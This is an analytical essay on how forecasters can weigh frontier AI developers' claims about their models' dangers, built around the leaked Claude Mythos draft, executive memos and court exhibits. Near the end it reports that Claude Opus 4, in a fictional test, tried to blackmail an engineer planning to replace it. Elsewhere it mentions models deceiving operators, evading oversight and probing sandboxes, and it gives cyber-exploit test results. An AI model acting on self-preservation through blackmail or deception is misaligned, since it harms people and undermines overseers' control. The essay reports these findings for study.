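# How forecasters should weigh AI developers' claims about their own models' dangers

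## What developers say about their models' dangers, and where they say it

A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models. They also test these models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. They hold most of the evidence on these abilities, and governments depend on them for it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, relies on developers to manage the risks and disclose their evidence while giving public bodies the power to check. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks.

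A developer may describe its new model's dangers one way in public and another way internally. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, reported one such case, in which a leaked draft placed Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and a spokesperson spoke of "meaningful advances". A forecaster outside the company must still estimate, say, the chance that the model plays a part in a serious cyberattack within a year. To do that, the forecaster needs a way to interpret the gap between a developer's internal records and its public statements about a danger.

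### The channels

Developers describe their models' dangers through at least seven channels. The entries below for emails, drafts, press statements and essays reflect ordinary company habits, which vary. Law or published policy governs more of what developers do in the other channels.

| Channel | Who writes it | For whom | Who approves it | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal email or memo | An employee or executive | Colleagues | Usually nobody | Colleagues may correct it; a court may obtain it years later |
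| Draft announcement | Communications and product staff | The public, eventually | Nobody yet | Little, until the company publishes it |
| System card (the report a developer publishes with a model) | Research and safety staff | Customers, researchers, regulators | Senior staff | California can seek a fine; outside testers may contradict it |
| Risk report (a longer argument about how much risk the models pose) | In-house specialists | The public, the board, employees, sometimes outside reviewers | At Anthropic, the chief executive and one other officer | As for a system card |
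| Press statement | Communications staff | Journalists and their readers | Communications and legal staff | Embarrassment; a possible fine if it concerns catastrophic risk |
| Executive's essay | The executive, often with help | The public, politicians, recruits | Mostly the executive | Mainly a loss of reputation |
| Securities filing | Lawyers and executives | Investors and their regulator | The officers and directors who sign | Investors can sue the company and individuals |

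System cards and risk reports overlap so much that they are easy to confuse. A system card comes out with a model, and California accepts it as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, requires a risk report every three to six months, whether or not there is a new model. The report covers all public models and some internal ones. In it, Anthropic must also state how much risk remains after safeguards and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

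Specialists at Anthropic draft the risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed with the models, so the people judging the risk also have a launch to consider. There are some checks on them. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report if Anthropic's case for proceeding relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. Outside review is required if the trust requests it, or if Anthropic has heavily redacted a report on a "highly capable" model, which the research institute GovAI calls a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. GovAI also points out that Anthropic can use these reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high and still proceed.

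Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) also published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European rules. When the company says it has followed its framework, it is worth checking which one it means.

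California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. The wording covers any statement, so it appears to apply to press releases as well as system cards. But it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), only the state's Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model.

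Under securities law, more people can be sued, and by more claimants. The U.S. Code's *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* allows buyers of the shares to sue the company, everyone who signed the filing, every director and every underwriter if the filing misstates or omits a material fact. Directors and underwriters are not liable if they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the text, but the company has no such defence. Because it can be sued for omissions, its lawyers have good reason to list many risks. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that risk factors, the warnings that the law requires, fill 93 of the 335 pages that Anthropic filed in October 2026.

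Executives can speak much more freely when they speak for themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25% (cited in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Forecasters should treat this as his personal estimate, not as a company finding.

### Three readings of a gap

When an internal text makes a danger sound worse than the company's public statement does, it is natural to suspect that employees were candid with each other and the company softened the message for the public. If that is right, the alarming claims should rest on test results that existed when the claims were written. They should also appear in documents not meant for outsiders, such as a memo on who may use the model. Finally, forecasters should find that people at the company acted on the claims by restricting access or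 delaying a launch that would have earned money.

The internal text may instead be unpublished marketing copy, and the public statement a more restrained version from which researchers or lawyers removed the superlatives. Headings, a publication date, comparisons with rival products and earlier launch drafts in the same excited tone all suggest this. The system card is a good check. If its results fall well short of the draft's claims, the draft was probably exaggerated, unless the testers put little effort into elicitation (getting the model to perform as well as it can).

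The company may also have written both the internal and the public text for effect. Fortune (2024) quoted an email from the planning of OpenAI, in which Elon Musk objected to a $100 million fundraising target and wanted "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. He proposed announcing $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not provide. By OpenAI's account, the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The email concerns money, not danger, but it is an internal record about what to tell the public. OpenAI released it during a lawsuit that Musk had brought, and chose what to release. Messages about how a line will sound are the best evidence that a company wrote both texts for effect. It is also evidence if both texts cluster around a funding round, a court case or a hearing.

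Tone is almost no help in telling the three explanations apart, since all of them predict an alarming internal text. Raw test results and records of how employees responded to them are much more useful, because people seldom produce those to impress an outsider.

Some gaps are not real. The two texts may concern different versions of a model, or different questions altogether.

### Four meanings of "dangerous"

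People use the word "danger" for at least four things. One is capability, or what the model can do. Developers build their safety policies largely around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards. Another is propensity, or what the model tends to do. A model might be able to deceive its operators but hardly ever do it.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has developers look at both their models' capabilities and their propensities. The law firm BCLP lists some of the code's examples: capabilities include skill at cyberattack and the ability to evade human oversight, and propensities include lawlessness and misalignment with human intent.

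Another question is whether the safeguards hold. These include filters that block certain requests, monitoring of users, and security around the model's files. The last question is how much harm will follow, which depends heavily on people the developer does not control, such as attackers and the defenders who may or may not have patched their systems.

A forecaster can accept a developer's claim about a model's capabilities and still expect little harm. Suppose the question is whether criminals will use a particular model for a large and damaging cyberattack within a year. To use invented figures, there might be a 90% chance that the model has the skill, a 50% chance that a competent group then tries to use it, a 20% chance that the group gets past the safeguards if it tries, and a 30% chance that the attack does serious damage if all of that happens. Multiplying these gives a 2.7% chance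 of such an attack. For harm that a model might do unprompted, the forecaster would replace the criminals' intentions with the model's propensity to cause that harm.

When an internal memo calls a model dangerous and a press statement calls it safe to release, both may be accurate, because the memo could be about the model's capabilities and the statement about its filters.

### From a vague claim to a dated question

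Most public claims need rewriting before forecasters can assign them probabilities. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" its Critical threshold. It is hard to say what would have made either statement false.

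A forecaster reading them that month could have asked instead: "Will OpenAI state in a system card or other official publication, by 31 December 2026, that Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity threshold?" This question has a date, a place to look and a yes or no answer. But OpenAI was already preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), and could change the threshold before answering. Adding "as the framework defined it on 7 August 2026" would keep such a change from affecting the question, though OpenAI would still be judging its own model.

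Amodei's warning of September 2026 is harder to test. According to Ortutay, he said that in six to 12 months an AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to seize control of the whole internet. That window closes in September 2027. The warning is about ability, which nobody will test on the real internet, so forecasters need substitute questions. For ability, they could ask, "Will a government AI testing institute report, by 30 September 2027, that a group of AI agents took control of most machines on a test network of at least 1,000 computers without human help?" For harm, they could ask, "Will the US cybersecurity agency, by the same date, attribute an intrusion into at least 1,000 organisations to AI agents acting without step-by-step human direction?"

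The figure of 1,000 is arbitrary in both questions. A "no" on the harm question would not refute Amodei's claim, because safeguards might hold or nobody might try to cause the harm. A "yes" on the ability question would still fall well short of what he described. The forecaster should write down at the start how to count silence from the named agency, which should normally be as a "no".

### Prior, odds and the likelihood ratio

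A forecaster needs a rule for how far a developer's statement should change a forecast. The rule starts with the prior probability, which is the probability the forecaster gave before seeing the statement. Suppose a developer claims that its new model can break into a well-defended company network unaided, and the record of earlier models suggests a 20% chance that it can. The prior odds are then 20 to 80, or 1 to 4.

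The developer now announces that the model is a serious cyber risk. The likelihood ratio is the probability of that announcement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Bayes' rule then gives

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

If the developer would make the announcement 90% of the time when the claim is true and 60% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the odds rise from 0.25 to 0.375. Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives a probability of about 27%, up seven points from 20% before the announcement.

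If the developer would make the same announcement 90% of the time in both cases, the ratio is 1 and the forecast stays at 20%, however grave the wording. A statement the developer would make either way gives forecasters no information. "Our most capable model yet" gives them almost none, since it is true of almost every flagship release.

The same arithmetic applies when a developer says nothing, and the absence of a customary warning can shift a forecast more than the warning would have. With the original 90% and 60%, the chance of no announcement is 10% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false. That ratio of one quarter lowers the forecast from 20% to about 6%. Silence is weaker evidence where the law bans false statements about catastrophic risk, because the ban gives a developer a reason to say less.

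Economists use "cheap talk" to mean a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and that nobody can directly check, and "costly signal" to mean an action that the speaker would lose too much by taking if the claim were false. eWeek reported that in August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it strengthened its safeguards. If a developer would take such a step 60% of the time when its claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 6, which raises a forecast that the claim is true from 20% to 60%. A developer that was short of computing power or wanted to placate a regulator might have paused anyway, in which case the ratio would be closer to 1.

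## Establishing what a leaked document is: the draft announcement of Claude Mythos

How much a leaked sentence should change a forecast depends on the kind of document it comes from. A tester writing a log would seldom describe a model with mediocre results as far ahead of its rivals, but someone drafting a press release might. Journalists tend to call both "internal documents", so forecasters have to work out which kind they are reading.

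### Seven checks, in order

1. Is it authentic? The best evidence is an acknowledgement from the company, or the company's having handed the document over in a lawsuit. Failing that, it helps if two outsiders have examined the files separately. A genuine document can still mislead if someone has cut it, and many leaks reach the public only as excerpts.
2. Who wrote it? People who ran the tests know what the model failed at. People who write about the tests may know only the summary.
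3. Who was meant to read it? An email to one colleague and a memo to 2,000 are both internal, but the author of the memo should expect a journalist to get hold of it.
4. What stage had it reached? Early drafts often contain claims that nobody has checked. If there is a later version, the changes may tell the forecaster more than either text does alone.
5. What decision did it serve? If managers used the text to decide whether to launch, its author had a reason to get the facts right. If it only announces their decision, its author had a reason to make the decision sound good.
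6. How did it get out? Someone may have leaked it, planted it, mislaid it or given it to a court, and each route favours different documents.
7. What else was in the file that nobody published? Suppose a company holds ten memos about a model, nine dull and one frightening, and a source passes on the frightening one. Readers will conclude that the company was frightened.

The first check is whether the document is authentic, because the other answers are worthless if it isn't. The last check is usually the hardest because it requires reasoning about documents that no outsider has seen.

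### Why internal records are not automatically candid

Internal memos can be slanted, just as public statements can, because the writer usually wants something from the readers. A safety team asking for more computing power has a reason to exaggerate a danger, while a product team that wants a launch date has a reason to play it down. A chief executive writing to the whole staff may mainly want to keep them from leaving.

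Engineers also put warnings in writing to protect themselves. A written warning can protect them from blame if the model does harm, and they lose little if it doesn't. It therefore helps to know how often a particular engineer warns. In an invented example, one engineer warns before 90% of dangerous launches and 80% of harmless ones. His warning has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it raises a 20% forecast of danger only to 22%. A colleague warns before 60% of dangerous launches and 5% of harmless ones. Her ratio is 12, so the same warning from her raises the forecast from 20% to 75%.

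Some companies train their staff to write with lawsuits in mind. The best-documented case is Google, which Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search (*United States v. Google*). He found that Google had for years told employees to avoid terms such as "market share", and that employees copied lawyers on messages that asked for no real legal advice. He thought the training had worked, because the case contained few of the incriminating emails that had hurt Microsoft in its antitrust trial a generation earlier. If AI developers train people in the same way, a bland internal record is poor evidence that a model is safe. An alarming message that someone wrote despite the training would be stronger evidence of danger.

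Candid people also get things wrong, especially early on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the model in the March leak, reports that in the first weeks of internal use, employees made several claims that the model had delivered a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. If those first messages had leaked, outsiders would have read sincere internal accounts that overstated what the model could do.

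An organisation may also want a leak. The legal scholar David Pozen studied such leaks in the US government in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013). Presidents denounce leaks of classified information, yet prosecutors had brought only about a dozen criminal cases over them in the country's history. Part of Pozen's explanation is that officials use leaks themselves. They plant information with journalists while posing as unauthorised sources, because readers trust a secret more than a press release. This works only while real leaks continue, since if the government punished every real leaker, everyone would recognise the remaining disclosures as plants. Pozen also describes a large middle category he calls "pleaks", in which a senior official talks to a reporter without being clearly permitted or forbidden to.

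Unlike a government, a company can dismiss a leaker without a trial and has no classification system to mark its secrets officially. But an AI developer also has an incentive to plant leaks, because investors may believe a leaked claim about a model more readily than an advertised one. Signs of a plant include a single well-chosen document, nothing in it that embarrasses the company, convenient timing and no visible effort to find the source. A denial is weak evidence against a plant, because a company that had planted the story would deny it too.

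### The checks applied to the Mythos leak

The Mythos draft passes the first check easily. Nolan reported on 26 March 2026 that Roy Paz of the security company LayerX and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge had both examined the material, and Anthropic confirmed that it was training and testing such a model.

Nolan does not name the draft's author. But the file was in Anthropic's content management system, which the company uses to publish its blog, and it consisted of structured data for a web page, with headings and a publication date, so it was written for the public. At least the branding was unfinished. The draft used the name Claude Mythos in some places and Claude Capybara in others, apparently for the same model, while the announcement that Anthropic eventually published used only Mythos.

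The draft also does not seem to have helped anyone make a decision. It explained to readers a plan to release the model first to organisations that defend computer networks. An assessment written to help executives choose that plan would have discussed alternatives and weighed test results.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, explains that the draft leaked because the system storing it made every uploaded file public by default unless a user marked it private. Anyone with some technical knowledge could request a list of the files and download them without logging in. After Fortune told Anthropic about the problem, the company fixed it and blamed "human error".

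The rest of the cache makes it unlikely that Anthropic planted the draft, even though the timing, 12 days before the launch, would suit a plant. Pauwels counted close to 3,000 unpublished files, many of them discarded banners and logos. They included an image whose title described an employee's parental leave and a PDF with details of a private retreat for European chief executives at an 18th-century manor. Anthropic also had little to gain from a story about its own poor security when it was about to present itself as a guardian of the world's software. Whether the draft was planted matters less than it would for a memo, because Anthropic wrote it to influence the public either way.

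An advantage of an accidental leak is that no insider picked the document to make a point. The available material was still selected in two ways. Fortune described only a handful of the files, and the cache held only what somebody had uploaded to a publishing tool, where nobody would expect to find test logs or a memo arguing about whether to launch.

Such records almost certainly existed. According to the system card, Anthropic made an early version of the model available to its staff on 24 February, a month before the leak. It first held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, a step it had not taken with any earlier model. Outsiders have not seen the records of that review. The lack of a frightening risk assessment in the cache is therefore not evidence that Anthropic hadn't written one.

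Anthropic called the files "early drafts of content considered for publication". It had an interest in playing down the lapse, but the other evidence also indicates that the leaked document was a draft announcement. Headlines about a company's secret fears were therefore wrong about the type of document, regardless of what the model could do.

### Three texts compared

Fortune asked Anthropic about the draft, and a spokesperson replied the same day. On 7 April, Anthropic published the launch page, *Project Glasswing* (2026), along with the system card and a technical post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The table compares each claim in the draft with the April texts.

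| Subject | Draft, leaked in March | Reply to Fortune, 26 March | Published texts, 7 April | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed" | "a step change and the most capable we've built to date" | Anthropic's "most capable frontier model to date", with scores | Kept, with evidence added |
| Cyber ability against rivals | "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" | No mention of rivals | "the most cyber-capable model we have released"; the first to complete one outside tester's simulated attack | Narrowed, with some evidence added |
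| Cyber ability against Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best | "dramatically higher scores" | "meaningful advances" | 83% against 67% on one test; 181 working exploits against 2 on another | Kept, with evidence added |
| Flaws found in real software | None in the reported passages | None | Thousands of serious flaws, some in every major operating system and browser | New and stronger; outsiders could check few of them |
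| Present danger | "unprecedented cybersecurity risks" | None stated | Fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe" | Kept in other words |
| Future models | A coming wave that will "far outpace the efforts of defenders" | Nothing | Such abilities will soon spread; attackers may gain at first, but defenders should gain in the end | Kept, with a hopeful forecast added |
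| Release | Early access for defenders; not ready for general release | A few early customers, "standard practice across the industry" | No plan for general release | Strengthened |
| Running cost | Expensive | Nothing | A price list | Dropped from the account of the release |

The draft's boldest claim compared the model with every other model, and Anthropic did not repeat it in that form. In its April texts, the company mostly compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models. The evidence on rivals came from outside testers, who had the model try to break into a simulated corporate network. They thought the task would take an expert more than ten hours, and no other frontier model had completed it. In May, *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) returned to the broader comparison, calling the model a "step-change over previous frontier models"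 at developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. By then the AI Security Institute, a British government body, had also found a step up in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in a field it described as already improving rapidly.

"Dramatically higher scores" covers results of very different sizes. CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description. Mythos Preview scored 83%, 16 points higher than Opus 4.6, which is a solid gain but one that few people would call dramatic. In a test on Firefox, Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

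According to the system card, almost all of the 181 successful exploits relied on the same two Firefox flaws, which Mozilla had already patched. The test also left out the browser's sandbox, which normally contains an attack, and other defences. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still beat the older models. Across both versions of the test, it used four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 used one. The jump in skill is real, but a forecaster who treated the ratio of 181 to 2 as a measure of added danger would be badly wrong.

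One of the April claims was stronger than anything in the reported parts of the draft. On the launch page, Anthropic said without qualification that the model had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities". In another Anthropic text published within hours of that page, Carlini and colleagues wrote that they could not be certain the flaws were that serious. Hired experts had reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, but the claim of thousands depends on the remaining reports being as good.

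Outsiders could not check most of these flaws in April, because over 99% of them had no patch yet and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published hashes for some of them. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text. When Anthropic later releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text existed in April. The researchers promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers. A matching hash does not prove that the flaw was serious, but an empty promise would be exposed within months, so Anthropic risked more by making it than by making a claim nobody could check.

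On the launch page in April, Anthropic warned of severe fallout, but in the system card it concluded that "catastrophic risks remain low". The two statements address different questions. The second is a judgement under the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the four risks Anthropic lists beneath it are known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic adds that the policy did not require it to withhold the model.

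Anthropic's stated reason for the limited release changed between the texts, which matters more than the change in adjectives. In the draft, Anthropic said the model was expensive to run as well as dangerous. Davies reported in *What is Anthropic's Mythos?* that the company was trying to make it much more efficient before any general release. In April, Anthropic cited only the danger. Restricting a model that could have earned billions would be a costly signal of real concern, but Anthropic would give up much less by restricting one it could not yet afford to serve widely. The draft is the better source on this point because it includes a commercial reason that Anthropic later had no need to mention.

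### Which reading of the gap fits

On most points, the finished announcement was as strong as the draft or stronger. We would expect it to be milder if Anthropic had been candid internally and soothing in public. Only the reply to Fortune was mild, and a spokesperson gave that to a reporter who had just caught the company off guard. Davies also cites an Axios report that Anthropic was privately telling senior US officials at the time that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Anyone who decided on 27 March that Anthropic was hiding the danger would have been wrong, because the company was preparing to publicise it.

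The evidence best fits the second reading, that the leaked text was unpublished marketing copy, though less exaggerated than such copy might be. The published material dropped the superlative about rivals but kept most of the other claims and supported them with test results. Some of those results came from outside testers, who also reported failures. For example, the model could not complete a simulated attack on industrial control systems, and in a harder test it found no new way out of a properly configured and patched sandbox.

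The third reading, that Anthropic wrote all of these texts for effect, is harder to rule out. Nobody outside the company has seen any internal messages about how the lines would sound. The private warnings to officials don't settle the question, because Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon that month and had good reason to look important to national security. But a text written for effect can still be true, and forecasters have to rely on the test results either way.

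In March, the draft was excellent evidence for a question such as "Will Anthropic release a model above its Opus tier to a restricted group by 30 June?", because draft announcements are a good guide to future announcements. For a question about cyberattacks, it justified a small adjustment to the forecast until the test results came out. After 7 April it justified none, because the draft and the launch page are two versions of one announcement, and adjusting for both would count the same evidence twice.

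### Two memos about a rival

Dario Amodei's memo of 27 February 2026 was more fully internal, since he addressed it to his own staff. That day the Pentagon had said it would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI had just announced its own Pentagon deal. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* describes a 1,600-word text sent to more than 2,000 employees. In it, Amodei called the kind of safeguards in OpenAI's deal "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater".

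We know the memo is authentic because Amodei apologised for it. It is also plainly an attempt to persuade. He closed by discussing how to stop OpenAI's account of events from working on its own employees, whom he called "sort of a gullible bunch". The memo reached the press within five days, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, reports that it drew criticism even from people who had sympathised with Anthropic in the dispute.

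The memo does not show what any model can do, but it does contain an argument about safeguards. Amodei wrote that a model cannot determine whether a human is supervising it or whether the data it is analysing belongs to Americans, and that users can often get around its refusals by lying about the data. This argument is more believable than his 20% and 80% figures because he was conceding weaknesses that Anthropic's models share with OpenAI's. He gave no measurements to support the figures, and he had lost a contract to OpenAI.

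In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone, said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and called it out of date. He also denied that Anthropic had leaked it. The apology is no more disinterested than the memo. According to The Decoder, investors were pressing for a truce that week, and Amodei was trying to reopen talks with the Pentagon. He did not specifically retract the memo's technical argument, which forecasters can judge on its merits.

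Denise Dresser, OpenAI's revenue chief, sent her staff a memo on 12 April, five days after the Mythos launch, accusing Anthropic of building its story on "fear, restriction" and the idea that a small elite should control AI. Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026) places the memo in the context of pressure on OpenAI to keep up with competitors ahead of a possible stock market listing.

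Dresser's line is very little evidence that Anthropic's warnings were marketing. She reported no tests of Mythos, and her job was to win business customers from Anthropic. She would have had reason to write the line whether or not the model was dangerous, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. It does show that a senior OpenAI executive saw talk of danger as a rival's sales pitch and wanted her staff to see it that way.

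Staff may be frank about revenue in a document that is useless as a guide to risk. The Decoder's *OpenAI's leaked memo says new "Spud" model will make all its products "significantly better"* quotes Dresser telling colleagues that selling customers several products "makes us harder to replace", which the company would be unlikely to say to those customers. She also praised an unreleased model, codenamed Spud, for its reasoning and reliability. The reported passages don't mention dangers, but that means very little, because hardly anyone would put a danger in a sales memo.

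### Court exhibits and private notes

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in April 2026 and put many more documents into the public record. The Ringer (2026) lists emails, texts and a diary in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wondered when he would get to "truly own my destiny". Court exhibits are likely to be authentic because the parties have a legal duty to produce the documents, and each side has lawyers looking for anything that the other has altered or quoted out of context. A diary also has almost no audience besides its writer.

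The problem is how the exhibits were selected. According to Fortune (2026), the court had to decide whether the founders' communications with Musk had created a charitable trust, and whether Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman had then violated it. Lawyers on both sides chose exhibits to answer these questions, so they had little reason to look for test results on a model's ability to write malware. An outsider who finds few discussions of dangerous capabilities in the exhibits has learned hardly anything about OpenAI's testing.

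The verdict also does not confirm what either side said in the emails. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted this finding and dismissed his claims.

The exhibits are much better evidence of how the founders thought about what to tell the public. *Steve Jobs and hiring* (Internal Tech Emails, 2026) reproduces an exchange from January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch. Demis Hassabis, who ran the rival laboratory DeepMind, warned Musk that releasing AI openly might be "actually very dangerous". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote to Musk that the company should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment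 purposes". Musk answered "Yup" to Sutskever's message.

A message like this supports the third reading of a gap, because the founders were discussing a public position partly in terms of its usefulness. It justifies some caution about OpenAI's early statements on openness, but it has no bearing on the danger of a particular model, because OpenAI was a few weeks old and had no frontier model. Hassabis's warning was also general, and he was trying to talk a competitor out of its strategy.

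People gave journalists the documents behind the New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of OpenAI, or let journalists see them, without a court order. According to Tech Brew's summary, the material included memos compiled by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes Amodei took while at OpenAI. One of Sutskever's memos opens with a list of Altman's alleged habits, beginning with "Lying". Amodei wrote that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself".

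Both men knew the company from the inside, and they reached similar conclusions. But both were in conflict with Altman. Sutskever voted to remove him in November 2023, and Amodei left to found OpenAI's main competitor. A memo that starts with a list of someone's faults is one-sided, even if every item is true. The reporters chose passages from hundreds of pages, and readers cannot tell what the rest would add.

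The most useful detail is the share of computing power that OpenAI gave its superalignment team, which was to work on keeping very capable AI under control. In mid-2023, OpenAI publicly promised the team a fifth of its computing power. The New Yorker reported that the team got between 1% and 2%, on the oldest hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. That would be at most a tenth of what the company had promised. This figure is easier to test than a judgement of someone's character, because it could be checked against computing records.

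Amodei's notes date from before he left OpenAI at the end of 2020, when its best model was GPT-3, so they provide little evidence about the dangers of its models in 2026. If forecasters believe the New Yorker's computing figure, they should put a lower probability on OpenAI delivering all the resources it promises for protecting people from a new model. They should not change their estimate of what the model itself can do.

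## Asking what the speaker gains from being believed

Anthropic wrote the Mythos draft to influence outsiders, so a forecaster needs to know what the company stood to gain from being believed. When a developer calls its own model dangerous, the claim may both attract customers and delay the model's launch.

### What a developer gains and loses by warning

The most obvious gain is advertising. A model that can find a way into a bank's network can also find the flaws the bank needs to fix, so a warning about the first ability also advertises the second. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* that organisations rarely "suffer commercial detriment by predicting calamity".

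A warning can also lead to a law requiring extensive safety testing, which would hurt a developer that already pays for such testing less than rivals that have skimped on it. Warnings can help with hiring too, since many researchers who could work at any frontier developer worry about AI and may prefer an employer who shares the worry. And a company without enough computing power to serve everyone can use a warning as an excuse for its waiting list.

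But warnings can also hurt the developer. A developer whose safety policy sets capability thresholds may have to build stronger safeguards before it can launch a model that it says has crossed one, and those safeguards get in the way of some honest customers. If the model later harms someone, the victim's lawyers can quote the warning as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that AI companies now face lawsuits over loss of control of their systems. Warnings may also frighten customers. In May 2026, Olson (2026) described this reaction to Anthropic's newest models in *Anthropic’s Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*.

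Politicians can also punish a developer. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that its public positions on safety could bring investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visa decisions (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The warning had some basis, since the company was already fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain designation in court. Anthropic also told investors that it expected to keep speaking out, so it presumably thinks it can bear the harm or that the benefits are larger.

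Anthropic's warnings about AI did not put investors off. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the company raised more than $81 billion in November 2026, in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The sale makes it hard to argue that warning of danger ruins a developer, but it doesn't prove that the warnings raised the share price, because nobody can observe what the shares would have sold for without them.

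The strength of each incentive depends on when the developer is speaking. A developer has more reason to look powerful in the weeks before a share sale, and more reason to avoid saying anything the other side could quote while it is fighting a lawsuit.

### Some dangers sell and others don't

A developer's incentives also depend on which danger it is describing. The entries in this table are judgements about motives, and a forecaster should revise them when assessing a particular company.

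| Danger | Who would pay for the ability behind it | Main cost of admitting it | Likely temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at cyberattack | Banks, software companies, governments | Pressure to restrict the model | Overstate |
| Help with biological weapons | Drug companies want the biology, but not the weapon | Filters that block honest biologists | Unclear |
| Speeding up AI research | Investors, and the developer itself | Calls for a pause | Overstate to investors, play down to regulators |
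| Deceiving its makers | Almost nobody | Customers stop trusting the product | Understate |

Cyber ability is the clearest case of a danger that also helps sell the model. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos included Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, all valuable customers for an AI company. By June, the programme had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*. We would expect that growth if the warnings were good marketing, but also if the danger were real and Anthropic wanted more defenders to prepare for it.

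The reception of Claude Opus 4 a year earlier is a useful comparison. Anthropic's testers had placed the model in a fictional company, where it read emails revealing that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model frequently tried to blackmail the engineer by threatening to expose the affair. Anthropic published this result in the system card, though customers would not want a model that blackmails people. *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (Goldman, 2025) describes a backlash on social media, where some people said the results made users distrust both the model and the company.

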